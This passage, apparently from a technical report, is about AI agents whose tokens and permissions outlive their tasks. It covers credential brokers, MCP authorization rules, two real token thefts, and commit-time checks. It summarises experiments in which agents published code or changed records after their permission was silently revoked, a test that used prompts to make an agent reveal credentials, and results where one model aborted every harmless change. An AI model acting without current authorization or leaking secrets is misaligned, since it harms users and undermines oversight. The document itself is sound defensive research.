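def accepts_listed(token, now):          # looks up the token every time
    grant = active_grants.get(token)
    return grant is not None and now < grant.expires

def accepts_signed(token, now):          # needs only the token itself
    return signature_is_valid(token) and now < token.expires
```

With `accepts_listed`, revoking a token removes it from `active_grants`, so the next request fails. With `accepts_signed`, the token itself contains the permissions, the expiry time and the authorization server's signature. The service can verify the signature without contacting the authorization server, which saves a lookup on every request. But revocation changes neither the signature nor the expiry time, so the service keeps accepting the token until it expires.

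Lodderstedt and colleagues describe two remedies. The authorization server can notify the service of each revocation, though no standard existed for such messages in 2013. It can instead issue short-lived access tokens, so a revoked permission doesn't last much longer.

A harness that revokes tokens at the end of a task can easily revoke the wrong one. Suppose it saved the first access token, and the handler has since used its refresh token to get another. When the harness tries to revoke the saved token, which has already expired, the server returns the success code 200 because the standard requires that response for invalid tokens too. The handler's newer token still works. Revoking the refresh token is safer, since a server that can revoke access tokens should then also revoke those issued under the same grant.

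Lodderstedt and colleagues expected programs to revoke tokens when a user logs out, changes identity or uninstalls an application. An agent's user may do none of these when a task ends, so the harness has to send the revocation request. The draft standard *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) would let an outside party, such as a company's security software, ask a server to revoke all of a user's tokens. That would help after a break-in, but doing it when the invoice task ends would also interrupt the tax return.

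### The 56-minute example

In the invoice program, the token was valid all day. Suppose the service issues 60-minute tokens instead, and the user has an answer after 4 minutes. The surviving handler can then read invoices for another 56 minutes. In general, if a token lasts L minutes and the task ends e minutes after the server issued it, the leftover access lasts

max(0, L − e)

minutes. If the handler also captured a refresh token, and renews access whenever its current token expires, the permission lasts much longer. In this timeline, the user notices the problem after two and a half hours:

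| Minute | What happens | Access token valid until |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The server issues an access token and a refresh token | 60 |
| 4 | The task ends | 60 |
| 60 | The handler renews its access | 120 |
| 120 | The handler renews its access again | 180 |
| 150 | The user revokes the refresh token | 150 or 180 |

If the service looks up every token and the server cancels the access token too, access ends at minute 150, 146 minutes after the task ended. If the service checks signatures offline, the last access token works until minute 180, 176 minutes after the task ended. If the user had noticed nothing, the handler could have continued until the refresh token expired, if it had an expiry date.

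### A token that expires during the task

A short lifetime can also cut off a task that the user still wants done. Suppose the user asks the agent to mark 70 invoices as paid, and the 60-minute token expires after the fortieth. The next request fails, and 30 invoices are still marked unpaid. The agent needs a record of where it stopped, or it may repeat some of the work after the user signs in again.

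Lodderstedt and colleagues warn that programs must be prepared for a token to become invalid at any time, since a user may withdraw the grant or the server may cancel the token for security reasons. A handler therefore needs code for this case even if its tokens normally outlast its tasks.

Automatic renewal avoids most of these interruptions. In the following table, we assume that a program renews each token as it expires and stops when the task ends.

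| Length of the task | 5-minute tokens | 60-minute tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | No renewals, 1 minute left over | No renewals, 56 minutes left over |
| 22 minutes | 4 renewals, 3 minutes left over | No renewals, 38 minutes left over |
| 93 minutes | 18 renewals, 2 minutes left over | 1 renewal, 27 minutes left over |

Five-minute tokens leave much less access after a task ends, but only if renewal stops with the task. If the handler renews the tokens itself, it can keep doing so after the task is over. The program that renews them therefore has to detect that the task has ended and refuse further renewals.

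### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The current revision of MCP went live on July 28, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) recommends short-lived access tokens but does not specify a number of minutes, so a 5-minute token and a 60-minute token could both comply.

The rules for refresh tokens are stricter in one respect. For public clients, which are programs that can't keep a secret, the authorization server must replace the refresh token each time the program uses it. An old copy in a log is therefore useless after the next renewal, but a surviving handler that makes the renewals itself receives each replacement. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) also lets the authorization server choose not to issue a refresh token, so a long task may need the user to sign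 in again.

The specification is more definite about where a token works. When a program requests a token, it must name the MCP server it wants to use, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other. A leftover token for the invoicing server therefore won't work at the calendar server. An MCP server must not forward the program's token to another service. If it calls an outside invoicing system, it needs a separate token from that system's authorization server. Revoking the program's token may leave this second token valid, and the MCP server could still use it for a background job.

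When a token lacks a permission that an operation needs, the program should request a new token that combines the missing permission with those it requested before. This rule is meant to keep other operations from losing permissions they need, but it also makes permissions accumulate. Suppose an agent reads invoices for one task and later needs to edit tax records on the same server. If the program follows the rule for the whole session, its new token still permits reading invoices after that task is over. A harness could prevent this by starting a separate authorization for each task.

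These rules cover MCP servers that communicate over HTTP, where authorization is optional. MCP has no rule on token lifetime for servers that take credentials from their environment.

### Credential brokers

Anthropic's vault and proxy for hosted agents are an example of a credential broker, which keeps the secret and makes requests on a handler's behalf. The handler keeps only a reference to the broker and a handle that identifies its grant. With an imaginary broker, the invoice program would look like this:

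```python
def start_task(broker):
    handle = broker.open("read invoices", minutes=60)
    def read_invoice(id):
        return broker.get(handle, f"/invoices/{id}")
    registry["read_invoice"] = read_invoice
    return handle
```

`read_invoice` is still a closure, but it captures `broker` and `handle` instead of `token`. If the harness saves a failed call or sends the handler to another machine, the data contains no secret that the invoicing service would accept.

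Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, built a broker of this kind for web requests and for commands on remote computers. An agent first registers a session, then requests a handle for a specific purpose, such as sending one kind of request to one address. For each call, the broker checks that:

- the session is active and the call comes from the process that registered it;
- the handle has not expired and nobody has revoked it;
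- the call is not a repeat of an earlier message;
- the handle has calls left in its quota;
- the request fits the permitted address and format.

The broker adds the secret and sends the request only after that. The tests used prompts designed to make an agent reveal its credential. With two comparison systems that gave the agent the secret directly, it revealed the key for web requests in every trial, but with CapSeal it never did. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request, which is negligible compared with the time a model takes to reply.

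The other security results were the same for all three systems. No agent revealed the credential for remote commands, and none used a credential outside its permitted scope, even without the broker. The experiments therefore support CapSeal as a way to hide web keys but provide no evidence that it reduces misuse. Jin and colleagues also didn't test a handle after its task had ended.

Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial broker, Corvic Security Vault, in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, where "tokens" means the pieces of text that a model processes. The researchers work for Corvic, which makes the vault, so they had an interest in a good result. On September 27, 2026, they ran code in the product's sandbox and looked for credentials in environment variables, files and request headers. They also sent requests to three websites that return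 whatever they receive, to see whether the vault attached a credential.

All 16 checks had the expected security outcome. The code had no GitHub credential, but its request to GitHub succeeded because the vault supplied one, and the vault didn't send that credential anywhere else. A request to another service failed because the vault put the key in a header, but the service required it in the web address. The failure exposed nothing, but it would have stopped an agent from doing its work.

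Kenney and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that they didn't test whether someone could capture a token during renewal. They also rated how much the vault reduces various threats, scoring each threat as likelihood times impact, up to 25. The score for replaying a long-lived token fell from 20 to 8, while the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgments, and none of the 16 checks tested either threat by ending a task and trying the connection again.

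### Whether a broker ends the leak

If the user has an answer after 4 minutes and the broker's handle lasts 60 minutes, `read_invoice` works for another 56 minutes. The handler can still read invoices even though it has no token, so all four conditions for a leaked permission still hold. CapSeal would behave the same way if the session stayed open and the quota allowed more calls, because it doesn't check whether the task has ended.

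A broker does make the leak easier to stop. In the program above, the harness could call `broker.close(handle)`, and the next call to `read_invoice` would fail. This works even if the invoicing service checks signatures offline, because the broker has the only copy of the token and stops using it for that handle. A forwarder inside the harness gives weaker protection when the token is in the same process, because other code there may be able to read it.

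This advantage disappears if the broker gives the token to the handler instead of making the request itself. The broker can then refuse to issue another token, but it can't take back the one it issued. Developers should check which kind of broker they have, because both kinds can keep the long-lived secret out of the agent's configuration.

Old permissions can also accumulate in a broker. If the broker renews its own access automatically, token expiry may never end the handler's access. A handle with no time limit could then outlast the access token it replaced.

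### Credentials issued for one task

*The Agent Access Model*, a proposal by Silverlock published by Cloudflare, suggests that a broker issue each credential for a particular agent, person and task, and that the credential expire no later than the task ends. For example, a grant might permit an agent to read three database tables for ten minutes. The proposal depends on controls over network traffic and tool calls. Cloudflare sells network and security services, so it has a commercial interest in promoting such controls.

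The credential would be a token tied to a separate cryptographic key kept by the harness. The harness would use the key on every request to prove that it was the rightful holder, so a thief who copied only the token couldn't use it, as they could with an ordinary bearer token. A leftover handler could still use the token unless another check stopped it, because it runs inside the harness and can use the harness's key.

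In Silverlock, an access engine must approve every action against the current task. Renewing a credential can't extend the task's maximum lifetime or restore a removed permission, so a handler couldn't use refresh tokens to keep running. Work that needs broader access has to start as a newly authorized task.

The broker must set the credential's expiry time before the task's finish time is known. If a task takes 4 minutes and its credential lasts 10, the credential stays valid for 6 minutes after the task ends. To meet the proposal's rule, the access engine must receive a signal that the task is over, or it will keep approving the remaining actions. If the task needs 12 minutes and its maximum lifetime is 10, the agent has to stop before finishing.

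Silverlock's main example is a scheduled job that compares two sets of accounts every night. Such a job has a definite start, a predictable length and a message that marks its end, so choosing a lifetime for its credential is fairly easy. A personal assistant in an open-ended conversation has none of these.

### Tokens stolen from two AI products

The most widespread documented misuse of an AI integration's tokens began in August 2025. Many businesses had connected Drift, an AI chat agent from the sales-software company Salesloft, to their customer records at Salesforce. Attackers stole the tokens for these connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) is the investigators' account for Google.

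From August 8 to at least August 18, the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. They then searched the data for passwords and for keys to other services. On August 9 they also used tokens from Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens on August 20, twelve days after the first known misuse. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Salesloft OAuth Breach via Drift AI* (2025).

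The attackers didn't need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, because the tokens were valid. Shorter-lived access tokens alone might not have helped much, since the attackers had also stolen refresh tokens. But businesses were still using the stolen credentials, and the investigators didn't report that any agent had kept a permission after finishing a task. The case shows how much harm attackers can do with a token while services accept it, but not how often agents retain old ones.

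A 2026 case is closer to a permission that outlived its purpose. In June 2025 Context AI released an office product whose agents could act in users' other applications. In March 2026 the company discovered an intruder in its cloud servers and shut down both the servers and the product. Context AI's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), published on April 19, acknowledged that the intruder had probably stolen users' OAuth tokens before the shutdown. The intruder appears to have used one of these tokens to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, the company behind Next.js. At least one Vercel employee had signed up for the product with a work account and granted it "Allow All" permissions.

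The attacker used that employee's account to get into Vercel's systems and read some customers' environment variables, according to Vercel (2026). Neither company's statement gives the date the attacker used the token, so it may have been before or after the product closed. Either way, users had no reason to leave the product with access to their accounts once it had closed. Shutting down the servers removed Context AI's copies of the tokens but couldn't by itself make Google reject the attacker's copies.

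Vercel gave its customers similar advice about the secrets they had stored with it. It told them to replace their keys before deleting a project or account, because a stolen key might still give access to the service it was for after the deletion.

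## Actions still pending when permission is withdrawn

Once a customer replaces a stolen key, the service refuses new requests that use the old one, but it may still complete requests it has already accepted. Forwarders and handles have the same weakness because a revocable forwarder checks its `target` variable only at the start of a call, and PORTICO checks a handle only before it runs the tool. In either case, the action may take effect seconds or days after the check.

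### Between the check and the effect

Suppose an agent pays invoices with a handler called `pay_invoice`, which the harness has wrapped in a forwarder. The invoicing service queues payments and sends them every ten minutes.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The forwarder finds `pay_invoice` in `target` and calls it |
| 14:00:01 | `pay_invoice` sends the request with the token |
| 14:00:02 | The service accepts the token and adds the payment to its queue |
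| 14:00:03 | The user changes their mind, and the harness calls `revoke` and cancels the token |
| 14:10:00 | The service takes the payment from the queue and sends the money |

From 14:00:03 the forwarder rejects every call and the service rejects the token, so the handler is no longer a leaked permission. The payment still goes out because the service checked the token when the payment entered the queue and doesn't check it again. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. The commit point, the last moment at which the service can withhold the payment, is 14:10:00, almost ten minutes after the revocation.

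A harness can request that pending work stop, but the work may continue anyway. The Model Context Protocol lets a program send a cancellation notice for a request in progress, but the server may ignore the notice if it can't cancel the work or has finished it before the notice arrives. *Airlock* (2026) lists similar limits in other agent software. A2A, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, tries to cancel a task but doesn't guarantee success. OpenAI's Agents SDK can cancel a run, but this doesn't stop a tool written as an ordinary synchronous function. CrewAI has no stop command, only limits on time and iterations.

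Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested what happens when cancellation is the only safeguard. In their test program, a worker process prepared an effect, acknowledged a cancellation request, and then sent the effect anyway. The receiving program accepted it in both runs. In another run, they also stopped the system from issuing new permissions, but the effect still went through because it was already on its way. Only a "fence", a rule at the receiving end that rejects anything relying on the withdrawn permission, stopped it. The fence worked in both runs of this test, and in two more with a restart and an outdated process. These few scripted runs on one machine show that the check has to be at the receiving end, but they don't measure how often real services accept late effects.

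Zhu and Wang also argue that a harness should be able to report that it can't determine whether a permission is finished. Their protocol reports success only when every part of the system has accounted for its pending work. If one service doesn't respond, the protocol returns "indeterminate", and waiting alone never changes that result to success.

The same uncertainty makes retries dangerous. If the reply to a payment request gets lost, the harness can't determine whether the service paid, and a second request may cause a second payment. *AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) treats the approval as used until the service confirms what happened. For services that can recognize a repeated request, the system checks the permission and records the request in a single step. Revoking the permission before that step blocks the request, but revoking it afterward blocks later requests without canceling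 the one already submitted.

### Checking permission at the commit point

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes commit-time authorization, under which the service checks permission in the same indivisible operation that causes the effect. In the invoicing service, the code might look like this, assuming that a payment becomes final when the service records the transfer:

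```python
def send_payment(payment):
    with database.transaction():         # no other change can come in between
        approval = database.approval(payment.approval_id)
        if approval.revoked or approval.effect != payment.effect:
            raise PermissionError("no current approval")
        database.record_transfer(payment)
```

The user's revocation can't take effect between the check and the transfer. If it reaches the database before this transaction, the service refuses the payment, and if it arrives afterwards, the payment is already final.

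An approval that nobody has revoked may still not be enough. Santos-Grueiro requires one complete justification, with up to five parts:

| Part | What it must establish | For a payment of invoice 1041 |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | The user approved this payment |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval still hold | The invoice has not changed |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps are complete | The goods have arrived |
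| Binding | The request matches the approved effect | The amount and bank account are the same |
| Eligibility | The route to the effect is still open | Nobody has cancelled this branch of the work |

The service's policy determines which parts an effect needs, but it must always require a grant and a binding. The rule is then

CTA_Π(x, C) ≡ ∃J ∈ C. Valid_Π(x, J)

Here Π is the policy, x is the current state together with the requested effect, and C is the set of justifications offered. The service may proceed if at least one justification J in C is valid, meaning every part of J holds now. An outdated justification doesn't stop the service from proceeding if another is valid.

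This protection works only if the service supports it. A harness can't add a transaction to somebody else's invoicing system, so it can at best check again just before sending the request. Where developers control the service, the overhead is low. Compared with simpler code for the same policy, Santos-Grueiro's implementation, COMMITGATE, added less than a millisecond on average to an operation that took about 50 milliseconds.

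### Approvals 3 and 4

A service can check each part separately and still go wrong. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket that an agent wants to update:

1. The ticket is at version 7, and its owner gives approval 3 for the update.
2. Somebody edits the ticket, which is now at version 8.
3. The owner gives approval 4 for the update to version 8.
4. The owner revokes approval 4. Nobody has revoked approval 3.

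| | Has nobody revoked it? | Does it match the current version? | Does it authorize the update? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes | No |

A careless service might look for a live approval and find approval 3, then look for proof that the owner had considered version 8 and find it in approval 4. In Python, the careless check and the correct one differ only in where the word `any` appears:

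```python
approvals = [{"live": True,  "version": 7},      # approval 3
             {"live": False, "version": 8}]      # approval 4

any(a["live"] for a in approvals) and any(a["version"] == 8 for a in approvals)   # True
any(a["live"] and a["version"] == 8 for a in approvals)                           # False
```

The careless check uses two facts that are genuine and up to date, but together they imply an approval that the owner never gave. This mistake is easier to make in a real system because one service may keep the approvals and another the version numbers. COMMITGATE prevents it by requiring every signed fact to identify the justification it belongs to. It rejects this combination because one fact belongs to approval 3's justification and the other to approval 4's.

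If the owner had not revoked approval 4, COMMITGATE would have allowed the update based on that approval alone. A machine-checked proof shows that when a policy requires a premise, any justification COMMITGATE accepts includes a live approval given at the current version. The proof assumes that the services sign honestly and never reuse an identifier. The mixture is a known way to fail, but it appears only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed and is not known to have caused any incidents.

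### Reservations that outlive a revocation

A transaction protects records in one database. If one service stores approvals and another stores tickets, the owner may revoke an approval just after the ticket service checks it.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation. The approval service checks the justification and issues a signed permit for one exact effect, which works once and soon expires. The ticket service uses up the permit in the same transaction as its update, so it no longer needs to ask the approval service anything. In one test, which counted time in ticks, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 with an expiry at tick 12:

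| Tick | Event | Can the ticket service still use the reservation? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The approval service issues the reservation | Yes, once |
| 11 | The owner revokes the approval | Yes, once |
| 12 | The last tick before expiry | Yes, once |
| 13 | The reservation has expired | No |

The revocation at tick 11 changes the approval service's records, but the ticket service checks only the reservation, so a reservation issued earlier still works until it expires. A signed access token has the same drawback, though a token may permit many actions for an hour and a reservation permits one. If a reservation lasts τ and each service's clock is within ε of the true time, the ticket service can use it at most τ + 2ε after issue. With a lifetime of 10 seconds and clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the longest delay is 10.2 seconds. Revocation would be immediate only if the two services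 coordinated every update or the ticket service checked for revoked reservations.

Shorter reservations leave less time for a late effect but are more likely to expire before use. With 16 workers in one program on a desktop computer, the typical delay between issue and use was 342 milliseconds, and almost no 100-millisecond reservation was still valid when its worker tried to use it. Running the workers as separate processes on a cloud machine reduced the delay to about 21 milliseconds, and 95.5% of the updates succeeded. When all 16 workers tried to update the same ticket, only one succeeded. Its update changed the version that the other reservations specified, so a longer lifetime can't prevent those failures.

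Santos-Grueiro compared reservations with weaker checks in 300 runs involving separate approval and ticket services. In some runs, the owner revoked the approval after a check had succeeded. The update still went through when the system checked only the ticket's version or rechecked both services without coordinating them. It never went through when the system used reservations. But the revocation always came before the approval service issued the reservation, so these runs didn't test the period in which a reservation can outlive its approval.

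### Flaws in three agent products

To find out whether such failures occur in practice, Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about flaws that the vendors of three agent products had fixed. In each case, a product could carry out an action that an approval did not cover. In 5 cases, something had changed between the approval and the action. In the other 12, nothing had changed, and the approval had never covered what the product ran.

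| What a person approved | What the product could run | Had something changed? |
|---|---|---|
| The command `sh ./script.sh` | A rewritten version of the script | Yes |
| A command in one directory | The command in another directory, after somebody redirected a link | Yes |
| An action that then waited in a queue | The action, although the operator had since tightened the policy | Yes |
| The command on the screen | A different program | No |
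| A file transfer on one machine | A transfer on another machine | No |
| A plugin at one fixed version | A branch with the same name | No |

GitLab's *GHSA-8g75-q649-6pv6* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw, an open-source agent. OpenClaw recorded the text of an approved command but not the contents of the script it would run, so a caller could get approval, replace the contents, and run the new version. GitLab's *GHSA-mwcg-wfq3-4gjc* (2026) describes a redirected link that exploited a similar gap.

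According to GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), OpenClaw removed spaces from the ends of words before showing a command to the approver, but ran the original text. If a program's name ended in a space, the approver saw the name of another program, regardless of when the command ran.

The 12 cases without a change were failures of binding. Faster revocation would not have helped, because there was no valid approval to revoke. Of the 17, the queued action is most like the late payment, because the operator had tightened the rules while the action was waiting. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro chose cases that fitted a definition, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

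### Revoked actions that counted as successes

An agent can complete a task correctly using a permission that has been revoked. Santos-Grueiro showed this with three customer-service tasks from τ-bench: changing an address, returning goods and cancelling an order. The experiment added a revocable permission to the customer's account. Five models attempted each task once under each of five conditions, for a total of 75 runs.

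In one condition, the experimenter revoked the permission immediately before the agent's first change to the database. Four models made the forbidden change in all three tasks, and the fifth, the small model Qwen2.5 7B, made it in one. The benchmark's official scorer counted all 13 of these runs as successes because it checks only the final state of the database. When the service checked the permission in the same step as the change, none of the 15 runs made a forbidden change.

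The models had no way to know about a revocation at that moment, so the result is a criticism of the scoring, not of the models. When a status check revealed the revocation, every model that saw the notice held back. (Qwen never asked for the status.)

A second experiment, in which agents fixed software bugs, had the same weakness in its tests. Agents had to edit code, test it and publish it, and the owner silently withdrew permission to publish to the production system. When nothing checked the permission, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published in all 12 of their runs, and every published fix passed the tests. When the permission was checked at the moment of publication, none of the 12 fixes reached production. In 11 of those runs, the agent then followed its instructions and published to a staging system, for which it had separate approval. In the other run, the agent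 stopped. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, even when the owner had not withdrawn permission.

### Telling the model about a change

A model might stop by itself if it knew it no longer had permission. Santos-Grueiro's largest study tested this with 18 tasks that changed records in local services. The instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. The owner then withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions while the agent was working. The agent received no signal in one version, received a notice in another, and had a tool for checking the status in a third.

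The table shows how often a model completed the task with an unauthorized change when the service itself didn't check:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

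Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's interface blocked many requests under its cybersecurity rules, which also cover harmless security work. Across the whole study, it blocked 107 of Fable's 288 runs, including every run of three tasks and none of six others. Fable's results therefore cover an easier, or at least different, mix of tasks, so they aren't a sound basis for ranking it against the other models.

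The first column makes the models look worse than they were, because only 14 of the 36 permission changes were visible through the tools the agent already had. Any agent that finished its task after one of the other 22 did so without permission. But even in the runs with visible permission changes, GPT made 8 unauthorized changes, Sonnet 9, Qwen 11 and Gemma 13. Fable made 6 in the 11 runs that its provider answered.

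A notice helped a lot, while a status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet did so in 12. Of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, 12 happened because Qwen sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before a notice could arrive. A better model would avoid some of the other failures, but it still couldn't respond to a notice that arrived after its last turn.

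A cautious model can also abort harmless changes. In a simpler experiment, a flag showed whether a record was still valid, and the model had to commit or abort a change. Qwen committed 207 of 215 flagged changes. GPT committed only 4, but it also aborted all 54 harmless ones. Anthropic's interface refused 109 of Fable's 270 runs in this experiment and 42 of 90 in another, which sent prepared changes to a single service.

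LangChain can require a person's approval before it runs a tool call. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the underlying record between the model's request and the execution, when the model had no turn to react. LangChain didn't check again, and all 28 affected changes went through. None went through when COMMITGATE was placed in front of the same tools.

In one LangChain case, an approval went out of date without any interference. All five models asked for two changes to a ticket at once, and the approver accepted both at version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second approval no longer matched the ticket's version when LangChain acted on it. COMMITGATE refused the second change every time, though many users would have wanted it to go through. The outcome depends heavily on which facts the policy treats as relevant.

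### Permissions that pass from agent to agent

When agents pass permissions to other agents, withdrawing one grant raises the question of who else should lose access. Revoking every permission that derives from that grant can cut off too many agents, as it did in the LangGraph workflows that Liu and colleagues replayed. Revoking permissions only within one organization can leave agents elsewhere with access they should lose. The researchers also simulated the withdrawal of 1,960 delegations in these workflows. In 880 of them, an agent in another organization should have lost access, and a method that looked only within the first organization missed such agents every time.

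To decide correctly whether a pending action should run, a system needs a record of more than who has access now. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an organization and two agents, in which Agent 2 has scheduled a data export. An arrow in the diagram means that one party has granted the export permission to another.

```
     History A                     History B

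   organization                  organization
        |                         |        |
        v                         v        |
     Agent 1                   Agent 1     |
        |                         |        |
        v                         v        v
     Agent 2                     Agent 2
```

Before any revocation, access is the same in both histories. Both agents may export data, and a chain of grants leads from the organization to both agents and from Agent 1 to Agent 2. The organization then withdraws its grant to Agent 1. In history A, Agent 2's pending export must not go ahead, because its permission depended entirely on Agent 1. In history B, the export is still authorized, because the organization also made a separate grant to Agent 2.

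A harness that stored only a list of agents with access would have the same list in both cases, so it would have no way to choose. The same problem arises when a sub-agent inherits its parent's permissions and the harness doesn't record whether the user also approved the sub-agent separately.

### Eight histories with the same access

Choi and colleagues prove that the number of such hidden differences grows very quickly. They count two histories as the same state only if every later sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. For one permission and N agents, where N is at least 2, histories with exactly the same pattern of access can be in at least

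2^(N(N−1)/2)

different states.

The proof starts with a chain of grants from the organization to Agent 1, from Agent 1 to Agent 2, and so on to Agent N. Every party can already reach everyone further along the chain, so a grant that skips ahead doesn't yet change who can reach whom. There are N(N−1)/2 such grants, and each may be present or absent.

With three agents there are 3 × 2 / 2 = 3 shortcuts, which gives 2³ = 8 combinations. All eight look identical to a system that records only current access. Later revocations can reveal each shortcut:

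| Shortcut | Grants to withdraw, if they exist | Who can then use the permission only if the shortcut exists |
|---|---|---|
| Organization to Agent 2 | Agent 1 to Agent 2 | Agent 2 |
| Organization to Agent 3 | Agent 1 to Agent 3, Agent 2 to Agent 3 | Agent 3 |
| Agent 1 to Agent 3 | Organization to Agent 3, Agent 2 to Agent 3 | Agent 3 |

For any two of the eight combinations, some later sequence of events leads to different correct decisions, so a system that must always decide correctly has to distinguish all eight. With ten agents there are 45 shortcuts and about 35 trillion combinations.

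Recording which of 45 shortcuts exist takes only 45 bits, less than the text of a six-letter word, so exact revocation can still be practical. The theorem does show that the system must keep a record of who granted what, because the access list alone isn't enough. A system can shrink that record by allowing each agent only one source of permission at a time, but then it can't represent history B.

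### Summaries of the history

Agents often work from a summary of earlier events, which can easily omit a grant that made no difference when the summary was written. Choi and colleagues tested this with pairs of cases that, like the two histories above, had opposite correct answers. A model got credit for a pair only if it answered both correctly.

Four open-weight models received an automatic extract of the events, limited to 256 tokens. With the extract alone, they got 0, 0, 0 and 2 of 16 pairs right. When a trusted system also supplied the correct decision for the current request, they got 16, 16, 16 and 15. The improvement shows only that the models could use a decision they were given. All four models got 0 with a dummy lookup that had the same format but no real information.

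Another comparison shows more clearly why the summaries failed. GPT-5.6 got 30 of 32 pairs right from the full history and none from the extract. The extract was identical for both cases in every pair, so no model could have done better than guess from it.

Letting models write their own records worked better, though not well enough for security. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 updated a limited memory as events arrived, then answered questions about a later revocation. Qwen got 57 of 96 pairs right from its own memory and 94 from an exact list of grants. Gemma got 61 and 88. The memory limit always left enough room for the exact list.

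Ordinary software can keep such a list without errors of this kind, and it can also enforce the result. Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two sets of 128 runs. All eight took effect in the set where Qwen's own decision was final, and none did in the set where a separate program checked each action against the list of grants.

### A handler inside another handler

Closures can depend on one another in the same way as agents do. Here a function builds a reporting tool from the invoice handler:

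```python
def make_report_tool(read_invoice):
    def monthly_report(ids):
        return [read_invoice(id) for id in ids]
    return monthly_report
```

`monthly_report` can read invoices only because it has captured `read_invoice`. It has captured no token itself. Similarly, Agent 2 can export data only through Agent 1 in history A.

If the agent built the reporting tool as part of the invoice task, the tool should stop working when that task ends. But if the user had also separately asked for a report every month, the tool should continue. Its code, its captured variables and the objects in memory may be identical in both cases. Even a capture set would not show how many times the user had granted the invoice permission.

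The outcome depends on what the harness passed to `make_report_tool`, regardless of what the user wants. If it passed a forwarder, revoking the forwarder at the end of the invoice task disables the report in both cases. If it passed the original handler, the report keeps working in both. Either way, one user gets the wrong result.

The harness can handle both tasks correctly if it records each grant and gives the monthly report its own forwarder when the user asks for one. If the two tasks have to share a tool, Zhu and Wang's protocol suggests a way to separate them afterwards. A worker with two independent permissions may continue after losing one only after the system has explicitly moved its work to the other in a single recorded step. Without that step, the worker could keep using the permission the user had withdrawn. Any payment it had already queued under the old permission would still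 need a check at the commit point.
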